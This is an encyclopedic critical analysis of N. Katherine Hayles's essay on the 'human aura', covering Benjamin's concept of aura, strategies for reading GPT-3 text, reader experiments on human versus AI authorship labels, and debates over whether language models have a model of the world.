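# N. Katherine Hayles's "Subversion of the Human Aura: A Crisis in Representation"

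## The essay, its setting and its idea of a human aura

N. Katherine Hayles's "Subversion of the Human Aura: A Crisis in Representation" is an essay in literary criticism about machines that imitate people. It appeared in the journal *American Literature* in June 2023. Hayles argues that chatbots, deepfakes and perhaps one day conscious robots weaken the special standing that people give to human subjectivity, including the belief that it is unique and superior. She calls this standing the human aura. She takes the word "aura" from the German critic Walter Benjamin, who used it in the 1930s for the authority that an original artwork has and its mechanical copies lack.

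Hayles, an American critic who trained as a chemist before she turned to literature, is Distinguished Research Professor of English at the University of California, Los Angeles. In her best-known book, *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she attacks the idea that a mind is a pattern of information that could exist without its body. In *Unthought* (2017), she argued that much of the cognition in people, other organisms and computers happens without consciousness. Her view of embodiment makes her suspicious of any program that sounds human and has no body, but her view of cognition keeps her from defending consciousness as what sets people above everything else.

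The essay is about twenty-two pages long. Only about two pages concern GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and how critics should read its output. These pages are in the first quarter, along with the opening on Benjamin, some remarks on whether robots could ever be conscious and a preview of the novels. Hayles spends most of the rest interpreting three novels with robot characters: Annalee Newitz's *Autonomous*, Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* and Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*. In the last page or so, she proposes an aura wide enough to include animals and conscious robots. The subtitle might lead a reader to expect a discussion of visual images, but the essay has only a few lines on them, about deepfakes.

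Although the essay came out half a year after ChatGPT, Hayles probably wrote most of it earlier. Her reference list shows that she consulted an online text generator in April 2021 and an interview with Ishiguro on 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release. The essay mentions ChatGPT only once, at the end of a sentence about free demonstrations. According to its editors, Raley and Rhee (2023), in *Critical AI*, the journal issue as a whole takes account of the situation before August 2022. This timing matters for how the essay treats machine-written text. Its only example is an experimental book, and it does not discuss the emails and homework that millions of people would soon hand over to chatbots.

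The pages on GPT-3 rely on a longer companion piece, "Inside the Mind of an AI", which was then forthcoming in *New Literary History*. Hayles later made this essay chapter 8 of her book *Bacteria to AI* (2025).

### Benjamin's aura

Benjamin rewrote *The Work of Art in the Age of Its Technological Reproducibility* several times. Hayles uses the second version, which he finished early in 1936 and wanted to publish, though only a shortened French translation appeared in his lifetime. He starts from the fact that an original exists in one place and carries with it the history of its aging and any changes of owner or location. This "here and now" makes it authentic, and its authenticity gives it authority, the weight that tradition lends to an object. Benjamin calls all of this aura. He also describes aura as "the unique apparition of a distance, however near it may be", and illustrates it with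 a person resting on a summer afternoon who looks at a mountain range, or at a branch that casts its shadow on him.

Copying by hand did not weaken this authority, because people could compare the copy with the original and call it a forgery. Photography does weaken it, for two reasons. First, a photograph depends less on the original, because photography can enlarge things or slow them down to show what the eye could not see in the original. Second, copies can go where the original cannot, as when a cathedral "leaves its site" to be seen in an art lover's studio. Many copies replace the single object, and people can view them at home. It makes no sense to ask for the authentic print when a photographic plate can yield any number of them. Benjamin finds the social basis of this process in the modern crowd, which wants to get closer to things and to overcome their uniqueness by possessing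 them in reproduction.

Film carries the process furthest, and with it Benjamin extends his argument to people. A stage actor plays to an audience in the same room, but a film actor plays to a camera, in front of specialists who can stop him and ask for another take, so his work resembles an aptitude test. He must act with "his whole living person, while forgoing its aura", because aura depends on presence and cannot be copied. But Benjamin writes that city people, who give up their humanity to machines all day in offices and factories, go to the cinema in the evening to watch an actor assert his own humanity in front of a machine. For this reason he thought film's most important social function was to establish an equilibrium between human beings and the apparatus.

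Benjamin traces aura back to ritual and gives reasons to welcome its loss. The earliest artworks served magic and then religion, and some statues of gods stood where only the priest could see them. Art made to be reproduced no longer needs this basis and can rest on politics instead. In a long note he adds that the decay of aura brings a huge gain in the scope for play. He also says that his concepts, unlike older ones such as genius and eternal value, are "completely useless for the purposes of fascism".

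Hayles reports this last point a little loosely. She says that Benjamin ties aura to genius in a prefatory note, but the passage is the first numbered section and does not contain the word aura, though the connection is a fair inference from what follows. More importantly, Benjamin says that his concepts are useless to fascism, but he does not say this of the loss of aura itself. He complains that film companies build a false magic around their stars, and near the end he remarks that gas warfare, too, has found a means of abolishing the aura. Hayles takes a similarly mixed view of the human aura, predicting that some results of its decline will be liberating and many will not.

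### From the artwork to the person

Hayles moves from artworks to people in a single paragraph. She takes from Benjamin the idea that machines can wear away the aura of something people revere. She says they now wear away subjectivity, the quality that humans "arguably value over all others". Because programs have become better at simulating how people behave, speak, write and look, the aura of the individual person comes into question. Benjamin's film actor was a person facing an apparatus. Hayles describes the new situation as "an apparatus becoming the person", in which the machine takes the person's place and presents itself as a speaker or a companion.

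Hayles first develops the case of the deepfake, a synthetic video or recording that passes for a real person. In a note, she refers to a 2018 video in which the comedian Jordan Peele imitates Barack Obama. She writes that deepfakes look, walk and talk like the people they resemble, but that the processes that produce them have little or no understanding of the world those people live in. Deepfakes are an example of what she calls the crisis of representation, in which machine products come to resemble human ones very closely while the bodies and processes behind them stay very different. She expects the crisis to affect photographs, films and novels as well.

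The Obama video is an imperfect example for the argument. Its voice is Peele's own impression, so there is still a person behind the apparatus. A deepfake also has an original, since it copies one identifiable man. Viewers who learn the truth call it a fake, much as a museum would with a hand-painted copy, which on Benjamin's account leaves the original's authority intact. The deepfake instead harms the people it deceives and damages trust in video. A chatbot need not copy anyone in particular, so if it threatens an aura, it is the aura of being human. Hayles's paragraph conflates this with the aura of being Obama.

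The mechanism has changed too. In Benjamin's account, copies do damage because they are numerous and can travel, even though nobody mistakes a postcard of a painting for the painting. Hayles attributes the damage to likeness instead. Benjamin also names a social force behind the decay, the crowd's desire for closeness, whereas Hayles names none at this stage and introduces capitalism only when she discusses the first novel. She can legitimately borrow his result without most of his explanation, but his essay then cannot serve as evidence that the same thing is now happening to people.

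Some pages later, when she introduces the novels, Hayles lists the claims that make up the human aura and that the novels put in question. These are that humans have an interiority, or inner life, that makes their subjectivity uniquely valuable; that they can use symbolic languages far more advanced than those of other species; that they have an exceptional capacity for ethical reflection, with foresight and planning; and that they have the right to stewardship over other species and the earth itself.

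Machines affect these four claims differently. Language and planning are abilities, and a program that writes well is some evidence that humans are no longer alone in having language. The claim about the value of an inner life is harder to challenge, because a machine without one could imitate talk about feelings perfectly and the claim would still stand. Stewardship is a right. Some rights depend on ability, such as a surgeon's right to operate, and others, such as the right to vote, mostly do not. If humans' right to stewardship depends on ability, a more able machine would threaten that right and might even acquire it. Hayles does not say which kind of right she has in mind.

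### Whether the transfer is new

Benjamin had already attributed aura to people. He writes that as photography displaced older, cultic ways of valuing images, those ways lasted longest in pictures of the human face, and that in portraits of dead or absent loved ones "the aura beckons from early photographs for the last time". He also writes that the film actor loses the aura of his own living person, and with it the aura of the character he plays. Benjamin had linked aura to people earlier, in his 1931 essay on photography. Its first illustration was a portrait of the photographer Karl Dauthendey and his bride, and Zimmermann (2021), in *Das Brautphoto Carl Albert Dauthendeys*, treats the picture as a key to how Benjamin developed the concept.

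Hayles's first note cites a 2008 article, "Benjamin's Aura", by the film scholar Miriam Hansen, who opposed readings that restrict aura to works of art. Hellings (2018), in *Faire (de la magie)*, quotes Hansen's description of aura as "a cluster of meanings and relations" that appears in Benjamin's work in various configurations and sometimes under other names. Hansen's later book, quoted in a Senses of Cinema review, stresses aura's "unstable, metamorphic, and relational character". On this view, aura happens between a perceiver and what is perceived. The philosopher Diarmuid Costello, whom Hellings also cites, goes further and attributes aura to the perceiver. For Costello, Benjamin's real subject was the fading of a whole way of encountering the world, including other people.

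If Costello is right, Hayles's thesis becomes a claim about how people perceive one another once they live among convincing imitations. One could investigate that claim by studying those people. Hayles instead offers novels, which can show what such a change might be like but not that it is happening.

Hayles is therefore not the first to extend aura to persons, but she changes Benjamin's idea in two ways. First, she nearly equates aura with humanity, so that losing the aura means losing the standing of humanity. In Benjamin, the actor gives up his aura but keeps his humanity, and the audience admires him for doing so. Second, she adds the notion that aura belongs to one species and raises it above the others. Benjamin's mountain range and branch both have auras, and neither stands above anything else. Hayles's closing proposal, which extends aura to animals, restores some of the breadth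 the word had in Benjamin.

The word "aura" combines uniqueness, presence and superiority, which can easily be separated. A chess program that beats every grandmaster ends human superiority at chess but leaves each grandmaster as unique as before. A good deepfake of a singer makes her face and voice repeatable without being better than she is at anything. Presence is a stranger case, because a robot in the room has a "here and now" of its own, which the film actor on the screen lacks. Evidence that machines have weakened one of the three is therefore no evidence about the other two, and a writer who refers only to "the aura" can shift from one to another without anyone noticing.

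Hayles's loose use of "aura" is partly defensible. Benjamin used the word loosely himself, and his friends complained about it. Hellings reports that Gershom Scholem accused him of changing its meaning to sneak metaphysics into a pseudo-Marxist framework. Zimmermann (2013), in *Aura as an operative concept*, thinks the history of the concept's use is a better guide than a hasty definition. The idea of authority inherited from tradition could also connect Hayles's different meanings. When she discusses Ishiguro, she mentions that former eras called this subjectivity the soul. Human standing would then resemble that of a cult image, an inheritance from religion that outlived the belief behind it, and a machine that could pass for a person would affect that standing roughly as the camera affected the image's. This is probably the strongest way to extend aura from artworks to people, though Hayles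 leaves it mostly implicit.

Theodor Adorno disagreed with Benjamin and, as Hellings recounts, held that commercial film had plenty of aura, though of a suspect and manufactured kind. Machines that imitate people might likewise acquire an aura of their own while people keep theirs, a possibility that the word "subversion" tends to hide. One example in Hayles's essay is a reader who treats a GPT-3 text as deep wisdom, whom she teases for having found an "artificial guru".

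The phrase "human aura" also has an older meaning. In *The Long History of the Human Aura*, Stolow uses it for the luminous haze or ring of flames that artists, healers and clairvoyants have pictured around the body.

### The special issue on critical AI

Hayles's essay belongs to a special issue on critical AI, a young field, largely in the humanities, that studies AI systems together with their history, labour, data and cultural meaning. Raley and Rhee, the issue's editors, accept "AI" as a loose but usable label for an assemblage of technologies and social practices that is also a concept and an ideology. They define the field's problem as how to think "from within the actual techniques, tools, and technologies" of machine learning and build new critical methods from that practical knowledge. They want scholars to work closely with the technology, able to use code notebooks and repositories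 and to understand the history of neural networks and the economics of the industry.

Raley and Rhee close with five lines of inquiry. The first is the history of AI, to counter the habit of discussing it only in terms of the present and future. The second is the human, as both a philosophical category and a species, with questions of inclusion, alienation and cognition. The third is epistemology, which covers how AI systems classify the world and produce knowledge about it. The fourth is rhetoric and aesthetics. The fifth is interpretability, where Raley and Rhee hope that literary scholars, as professional interpreters, can help with systems whose decisions even their makers cannot explain.

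An essay about the human aura plainly belongs to the second line, and its readings of novels belong to the fourth. But the editors, Raley and Rhee, qualify the fourth by saying that critical AI may resist treating cultural objects as its exclusive or even privileged site, and that such objects need interpretation particularly when they themselves use machine learning. The three novels Hayles reads only imagine it. In a note, the editors group her with the contributors who write on machine-generated text, but that is the smaller part of her essay, and even there she quotes none of GPT-3's output and reports no experiment with a prompt. The conscious robot is also close to the picture of AI that the editors distrust, in which AI is a single unprecedented being rather than a mass of data, hardware and low-paid work.

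Contributors to the issue disagree more sharply over whether to call AI alien. Hayles calls the AI mind "profoundly alien" to human know-how and wants critics to study it for that reason. David Berry, in one of the short statements that Raley and Rhee collected for their introduction, lists talk of AI's "alien" nature under magical thinking and argues that it distracts from who owns and controls the systems. M. Beatrice Fazi, in the same collection, is closer to Hayles and asks scholars to study machine thought without measuring it against a brain. Hayles comes closest to Berry's concern in her reading of *Autonomous*, where a conscious robot is the property of a cartel that enforces drug patents.

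## How to read a text that a machine has written

A critic reading a book that a person wrote with GPT-3 has to decide whether it matters which of the two produced a given sentence. Hayles calls reading as if it did not matter the "null strategy", after the null hypothesis in statistics, which attributes a difference between two groups to chance until the data show otherwise. She argues against it, but in *Inside the Mind of an AI* (2022), the companion piece to the aura essay, she traces it to French theory of the late 1960s, which seems to her to have anticipated text-writing machines by half a century.

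In "The Death of the Author" (1967), Roland Barthes describes literature as a place where all identity disappears, "beginning with the very identity of the body that writes". For him, the reader holds a text together. Michel Foucault's "What Is an Author?" (1969) takes up Samuel Beckett's question, "What does it matter who is speaking?" Foucault explains that names such as Buffon or Darwin in his book *The Order of Things* stand more for the rules that shaped certain concepts than for the men themselves. GPT-3 fits these theories closely because it has no self to express and builds its sentences from patterns in other people's language. *Presence in Language Learning Models* (Katz, 2023) quotes a similar remark by the literary scholar Ted Underwood, who imagines a graduate student falling asleep in 1982, waking in 2022 and taking language models for a triumph of cultural theory.

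Foucault's essay supports the null strategy less than Hayles suggests. Much of it concerns what he calls the author function, the role of an author's name in grouping texts and governing how people use them. A critic who followed him would ask why anyone credits a program as co-author, and what changes once they do.

### The case of Pharmako-AI

Hayles tests the null strategy on *Pharmako-AI* (2020), a book that K Allado-McDowell presents as a collaboration with GPT-3. The program's replies are in a different typeface. In the introduction, Irenosen Okojie writes that the exchanges show how people might draw on their surroundings in ways that suit their "spiritual, ancestral and ecological selves". In one passage, Allado-McDowell mentions being lucky to live among trees, with a clear view of the night sky. The reply mentions foxes, raccoons and deer, and continues, "I love the animals." It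 adds that the animals seem to accept the speaker, and that this makes the speaker happy.

GPT-3 had never seen a fox, so Hayles concludes that its words about one refer only to other words. At most, they show that in the text GPT-3 learned from, people who write about trees and starry skies tend to write fondly about wildlife next.

Hayles treats Okojie's introduction as an example of the strategy that Barthes supports. But Barthes denies that any text gives access to a writer's inner life, while Okojie finds something like an inner life even in a program's replies. Hayles connects them by saying that anyone who equates human and machine texts treats people as systems and systems as people. However, a consistent follower of Barthes would never attribute wisdom to GPT-3, so Hayles's remarks on the animals passage answer only Okojie.

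Hayles argues that Barthes's and Foucault's theories were always an exaggeration when applied to human writers. Shakespeare's plays differ greatly in style and complexity from those of Marlowe, Webster, Middleton and Dekker, who shared his language and era. A critic could lump these playwrights together if they had all been versions of GPT-3, but any Renaissance specialist would strongly object to doing so.

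The example shows that a common language and culture do not determine what a writer produces, but not that a critic needs to know about the writer. The differences are in the plays, and scholars who settle disputed authorship by counting common words find them without knowing about anyone's inner life. GPT-3 can also write in many distinguishable styles on request, as Hayles stresses. Her example would help her more as an argument about causes. Shakespeare's reading and his company of actors help explain why he wrote a speech as he did, whereas to explain a GPT-3 text, a critic has to look to the training data, the prompt and the person who chose the output.

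*Pharmako-AI* is a risky example because its replies may not be GPT-3's unaided work. Allado-McDowell says that they are direct transcripts, but in an endnote to the companion essay Hayles finds this implausible. The replies lack what she calls fragility of reference, the lapses about how the real world works that she sees in other GPT-3 texts. Certain repetitions also make her suspect that Allado-McDowell either wrote the passages or adjusted the prompts until the desired reply appeared. If she is right, the feeling for animals that Okojie found in the replies may have come from a human writer. In the aura essay, Hayles only hints at this doubt, writing that Allado-McDowell claims to have coauthored the book with GPT-3. Her test is also circular, because she takes lapses as the mark of a machine and, when a supposed machine text has none, suspects that a person intervened instead of reconsidering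 the rule.

Hayles takes from Rita Raley, one of the special issue's editors, the point that GPT-3's output depends partly on chance, so the same prompt leads to a different reply each time. Literary criticism depends on exact quotation, but readers have only the word of the person who quotes the reply. Hayles lists this among the supports for the null strategy, though it is a problem for every way of reading. The problem also applies less widely than it seems, because critics can quote a printed reply like any other page, and users can turn the randomness down to almost nothing if the company still offers the same model. Readers still cannot verify that a given prompt led to a given reply with no rewriting or discarded attempts.

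### Four strategies and a cat joke

Hayles wants critics to read machine text as machine text. She praises Matthew Kirschenbaum for doing so with a novel that a laptop generated on a road trip, using a camera, a microphone and a GPS unit on a Cadillac. Kirschenbaum treated its sentences as pure form and did not look for feelings behind them. But she finds that novel thin, and thinks that GPT-3 gives critics more to work with. She calls its texts "cracked mirrors" of human language and proposes four strategies for reading them:

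1. Speculate about the source texts that inspired a response.
2. Analyze the style of the response in view of the prompt.
3. Analyze how the response refracts human uses of language.
4. Analyze its ideological implications in view of biases in the source texts.

To show how a critic might speculate about sources, Hayles uses an exchange that the pseudonymous writer Gwern posted on his website. Gwern asks GPT-3 for a funny story about cats, with many puns on things like meowing or fur. In the reply, a cat named Bob feels unwell and does the only thing he can, which is search Google. He searches for "cat" and gets "All your base are belong to us", a badly translated line from the video game *Zero Wing* that became an internet joke. A search for "funny cat" returns "One small step for cat, one giant leap for catkind". Still not satisfied, Bob adds "cat pictures" and gets "That was no cat, that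 was a shoggoth."

A shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, a shapeless mass of bubbles as big as a subway train. Gwern objects that shoggoths are horrifying and asks what made the picture funny. The program answers that a picture of a cat covered in fur and resembling a shoggoth would be funny.

Hayles infers from this that GPT-3 has learned the formulas of jokes but not which combinations amuse people. It can open a joke in the usual way, produce a line that people online find funny, and adapt Neil Armstrong's words on the moon to a cat. Its last line has the form of a stock punchline, "that was no X, that was a Y", but lacks the twist that would make a cat and a shoggoth a funny pair.

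Hayles describes the joke fairly, but her account of its sources is guesswork. She sees no link between cats and shoggoths except that they are wildly incongruous. Yet Lovecraft was fond of cats and wrote a story called "The Cats of Ulthar", so pages about him may well mention both. That guess is at least as plausible as hers, and we can't tell from the joke alone which is right. A critic would have to search the training data, which OpenAI has not released, or run the prompt a few hundred times to see how often a monster appears, and whether one still appears when the request is about dogs.

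Hayles also detects a sly joke in Bob's use of Google, which she describes as the kind of search that GPT-3 uses to tell the story. But GPT-3 calculated likely next words from what it had learned in training, as she explains earlier in the essay, and did not search anything. She also passes over the most obvious failure in the exchange, that the story contains no pun on meowing or fur. A common explanation is that language models process text in chunks called tokens, which hide the spellings and sounds that puns rely on. This explanation also predicts trouble with rhyme and with avoiding a particular letter, which anyone can test.

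Hayles's example for style has a similar problem. Gwern gives GPT-3 the opening of a mock attack on AI, in the manner of the skeptics Douglas Hofstadter and Gary Marcus, and the program continues it with references to "mere, unenlightened humans". Hayles suggests that one could read this as the covert resistance of an oppressed speaker who has to repeat her oppressor's words, but she prefers to trace it to postcolonial writing in the training data, such as Gayatri Spivak's essay "Can the Subaltern Speak?" She acknowledges that both readings draw on the same evidence. She chooses between them because she already believes that GPT-3 has no self, so the close reading doesn't help establish where the phrase came from.

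The strategies work better as description. A critic can point out that a machine text has the tone of a resentful subordinate whether or not Spivak's essay influenced it. Hayles calls such interpretations "always contestable". Her wording sometimes suggests an inner life that she denies the program has. When she discusses a reply in which GPT-3 claims to know everyone's secrets, an example of her fourth strategy, she writes that the program senses antagonism in a prompt and reflects on its own procedures.

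### Whether words need an author

Hayles describes her view as a middle position, on which GPT-3 understands something but not everything. She relies on the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who holds that meaning comes in degrees and arises from connections between words and things or among words alone. GPT-3's texts would then have meaning within its umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as an organism can register it, which Hayles extends to machines. Those meanings may differ from the ones a human reader would give the same words.

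In "Against Theory" (1982), as Katz quotes it, Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels hold that "the meaning of a text is simply identical to the author's intended meaning". Their best-known example is a poem that waves leave on a beach. A passerby might decide that some spirit in the sea wrote it, in which case he has found an author. If he decides instead that it is an accident, he should conclude that the marks only resemble words. *Critical Inquiry* used the essay as the framework for a forum on AI in 2023. Katz explains that, on the essay's view, the output of a language model is not really a text, and people who find meaning in it are deluded.

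This theory, known as intentionalism, handles *Pharmako-AI* fairly well. Allado-McDowell prompted GPT-3 and published the replies, and a person can mean something by arranging text they did not write. An intentionalist can therefore ask what Allado-McDowell meant by including the line about animals without asking what GPT-3 meant. The theory does worse with everyday machine text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot how to reset a thermostat and successfully follows the answer has acted on marks that mean nothing. Knapp and Michaels could reply that the person merely treated the marks as if somebody had meant them. But chatbots regularly give usable instructions and waves do not, and intentionalism does not explain why. Hayles's position at least suggests an explanation, since the model learned its patterns from sentences that people meant.

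Katz describes a difficulty that exists even without machines. A student who imitates academic prose may use scholarly phrases without noticing which habits of high-school writing remain. A teacher can see this in the essay, but the student would not recognize it as something she intended.

Bajohr (2024), in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, asks instead what readers assume before they begin. He argues that, by default, they assume a human wrote the text and wants to say something. This assumption became visible only once machines could write texts too. In 1960 the computer scientist Theo Lutz published a Christmas poem in a German youth magazine under the name "electronus", without mentioning that a Zuse Z22 computer had generated it. Some readers complained about modern poets and others applauded. One did not understand the poem but felt there was something behind it. Only one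 recognized that a computer had written it.

As machine text spreads, Bajohr expects this default to give way to doubt about who or what wrote a text, and eventually to indifference. He reasons that people cannot bear permanent doubt and that no certificate or detector will remove it, so they will stop asking, just as nobody asks who wrote a street sign. He expects the default to last longest in literature, because readers tie literature most firmly to a human author, and memoirs may even gain from a promise of human origin. If he is right, most readers will come to use the null strategy by habit, whatever critics recommend.

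Bajohr's argument is weak where it moves from doubt about a text's origin to indifference about it. People have lived with forged paintings for centuries and still want to know which ones are real. One of Bajohr's own examples also counts against him, because the followers of the Twitter account @horse_ebooks cared about origin too, though they had hoped for a machine. They enjoyed the account's absurd sayings as the output of a broken spam program, and felt let down when they learned that a group of artists had written them.

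### Experiments with labels

If readers were already indifferent to origin, a label would not change their judgment of a text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in ninety-nine styles. They took thirty of these exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people each compared five pairs and chose the passage that better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

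| What the judges saw | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI models' choices of GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The human label raised preference for a text by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the AI models, measured as the difference between correct and swapped labels. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice in training. People also decided faster with labels, in about 90 seconds instead of 115.7, so they may have used the label as a shortcut.

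The human label carried Queneau's name, however, so some readers may have deferred to a famous author rather than to a human one. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found the same pattern, but only with AI judges. One exercise, which bans the letter *e*, also went against the trend. GPT-4's version used the letter nine times, and 6 of 33 people chose it when it carried the human label, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labeled correctly. The samples are small, but labels may matter less when readers can check a text against a rule.

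Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, of Villanova University, asked people to rate short stories. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that their 1,682 participants rated AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the top ratings went to AI stories that readers believed were written by humans. In the preprint, *Bot or not*, half of 1,498 readers were told that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, and both kinds of story scored better under the human label. Another 905 people tried to tell the two kinds apart and did no better than chance. Those who claimed expertise in AI did somewhat better than others, but those who claimed expertise in fiction did not.

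The preference for a human label has held up in a much larger set of experiments. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 with 27,491 participants, changing only what people believed about a text's author. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when people learned that AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. The statistical analysis linked the drop to how authentic the writing seemed.

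Readers therefore attach some value to human origin, even when they cannot detect it in the text. The human aura resembles Benjamin's in this way, since a museum visitor may also prefer an original to a copy that she could not tell from it. But the effect is modest. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) found with 654 participants that an AI label lowered opinions of a story but did not reduce the time people spent on it or what they would pay to finish it. The effect may also come partly from an expectation that machines write badly, which could fade as machines improve. None of these studies tracks the same measure over many years, so they cannot show whether the aura is weakening, as Hayles believes.

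Professional taste isn't a reliable guide either. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes a study in which writing experts judged human stories better than those from a simply prompted AI, while many ordinary readers preferred the AI's. After the researchers trained the AI on real authors' books, even the experts often preferred its work.

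These results don't show how critics ought to read. A follower of Barthes can treat the label effect as a prejudice to unlearn, and Hayles can treat it as a crude recognition that origin matters. The experiments also measured how much people liked a text or how well it matched a style, while the dispute over the null strategy is about what a reader may conclude from the words. Two readers might give "I love the animals" the same score out of ten, even if one believes a person wrote it and the other knows GPT-3 did. Only the first learns something about a person and can wonder whether that person is sincere.

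## Whether language models lack a model of the world

Hayles rejects the null strategy because she thinks GPT-3 has no model of the world, "only a model of language", a phrasing she credits to Isaac Mackey, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. GPT-3 converts pieces of words into lists of numbers, weighs each piece against the others around it, and calculates what is likely to come next. It learned to do this from text alone, so it can relate words to each other but has had no contact with the things they name.

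In the companion essay, "Inside the Mind of an AI", Hayles compares this with the way a small child learns. A caregiver says "cup" while lifting a cup to the child's mouth, and the child connects the sound with the object, the movement and the person. Hayles uses the philosopher C. S. Peirce's terms to describe the process. A child's first words are indexes, signs that regularly accompany their objects, as smoke accompanies fire. An icon resembles its object, like a tree in a picture book. Symbols, which are arbitrary, come later, when the child already has smells, movements and feelings to attach to them. GPT-3 also has a kind of index, because certain words regularly accompany others, but its indexes lead only to more words, so it can connect "tree" with "bark", "leaves" and "roots" without knowing what a tree is.

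The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, distinguished knowledge of facts and rules from know-how, which people learn through their bodies. Hayles thinks a neural network such as GPT-3 acquires some know-how of its own, for instance about style and genre, but only from representations, never from action. She expects this difference to cause the breaks she calls fragility of reference. She describes them as inevitable in the aura essay, and adds in the companion essay that they usually appear within a couple of paragraphs.

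### A machine that defends its honor

Hayles illustrates such a break with a reply that circulated online in 2020. Some philosophers were debating whether GPT-3 could be conscious, and someone asked the program. It answered that it was not a person, was not self-aware and could not feel pain. It called itself "a cold, calculating machine", then said it was responding only "to defend my honor".

The reply contradicts itself, because something with no self has no honor to defend. Noticing this requires knowing what the words mean, but it doesn't require having a body. GPT-3 has therefore made a mistake with language, the one thing Hayles says it has a model of. She also acknowledges that she couldn't find the prompt. If it asked GPT-3 to answer its critics, the phrase is an ordinary way to end such an answer, and it would pass as a joke from a human comedian.

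Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2020) give a better example in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In their prompt, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You sniff it, but you have a cold and can't smell anything. You are thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead," though anyone who has drunk fruit juice knows the mixture is harmless. Even this error has another explanation. Characters who sniff a doubtful drink tend to appear in stories about poison, so GPT-3 may have followed the genre.

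Two of Hayles's endnotes raise problems for her account. In one, she says that changing a few pixels can make an image-recognition program mistake a library for a lion, and she blames the program's lack of embodied experience. But such programs learn from pictures, so the mistake cannot come from having a model only of language. In the other, she reports that Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun had an instructor grade two GPT-3 texts as undergraduate work. The texts received an A and an A-minus, with praise. If breaks usually appear within a couple of paragraphs, they did not keep this instructor from giving high grades.

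Near the end of the same essay, Hayles quotes a conversation between Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Google's language model LaMDA. He described a kindergarten scene in which a girl gives a boy a dandelion and the boy squishes it in his fist. He later asked what would be there when the boy opened his hand. LaMDA answered that there should be "a crushed, once lovely, yellow flower". He had not mentioned the color, and the model had to keep track of the flower through several lines about the children's feelings. Hayles finds it almost impossible to believe that this exchange meant nothing to the program. One exchange that a Google executive chose proves little about how reliable LaMDA was. Still, the question was about what happened to a physical object, and a program that models only language should fail at such questions.

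The aura essay also contains some technical errors. Hayles states in a note that Google has taken over OpenAI, but it never did; OpenAI's main corporate backer was Microsoft. She was probably thinking of the transformer, the design GPT-3 uses, which Google researchers invented. She also writes that GPT-3 trained on about 45 terabytes of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives that figure for the compressed web text before filtering, which reduced it to 570 gigabytes. She suggests that GPT-3 may be the largest neural network ever created, although her companion essay lists Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, which has about three times as many parameters. These errors don't affect her argument, which depends only on GPT-3 having learned from text.

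### Whether meaning needs a world

Hayles's contrast between language and world combines two questions: whether words mean anything to a system that has never encountered what they name, and whether such a system nevertheless builds a usable picture of the world. The first is philosophical, but researchers can test the second. If meaning requires wanting to tell somebody something, a program might have a good picture of the world and still mean nothing by its words.

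In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and a communicative intent, which concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. In their best-known thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and starts to reply in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

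The octopus example is persuasive because the octopus fails to give useful advice about the bear, but a current chatbot would give sensible advice. Bender and Koller can reply that good advice without an intention behind it still isn't meaning. That reply is consistent, but it makes the argument depend on their definition of meaning, and the octopus's failure no longer supports it.

In a later article, Bender, Timnit Gebru and other colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch words together without reference to meaning. Hayles objects that the article assumes human cognition is the only kind that really counts. She also defends parrots, citing Alex, an African grey who called dried banana chips "bananacrackers". This example helps Bender more than Hayles, because Alex had eaten bananas and crackers and had a banana chip in front of him when he made up the word.

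Christopher Manning's view that meaning comes in degrees suits Hayles better. Manning (2022) illustrates it in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* with the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has some idea of what the word means, and someone who has also heard one has a richer idea. Someone who has only learned that it resembles an oboe has less of an idea, but the word still connects with India, reeds and music. Many people know about quarks or the Battle of Hastings only in this last way. Manning grants that language models' knowledge is often very incomplete and would benefit from sensory data. But in a passage that Hayles quotes with approval, he says that "they learn much about the world". She can't accept this and also hold that language models lack any model of the world, unless "model" means something more demanding than knowledge.

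Tobias Rees, a philosopher and anthropologist, answers Bender with a historical argument. As Hayles summarizes him, people in antiquity identified words with a divine order, and meaning became a matter of an individual's inner life only in the Enlightenment. Bender's idea of meaning is therefore recent, and GPT-3 may be leading people to another one. Hayles largely shares this view. The history shows that people have thought differently about language, but it doesn't show that Bender is wrong, because a recent idea can be true, as the germ theory of disease is.

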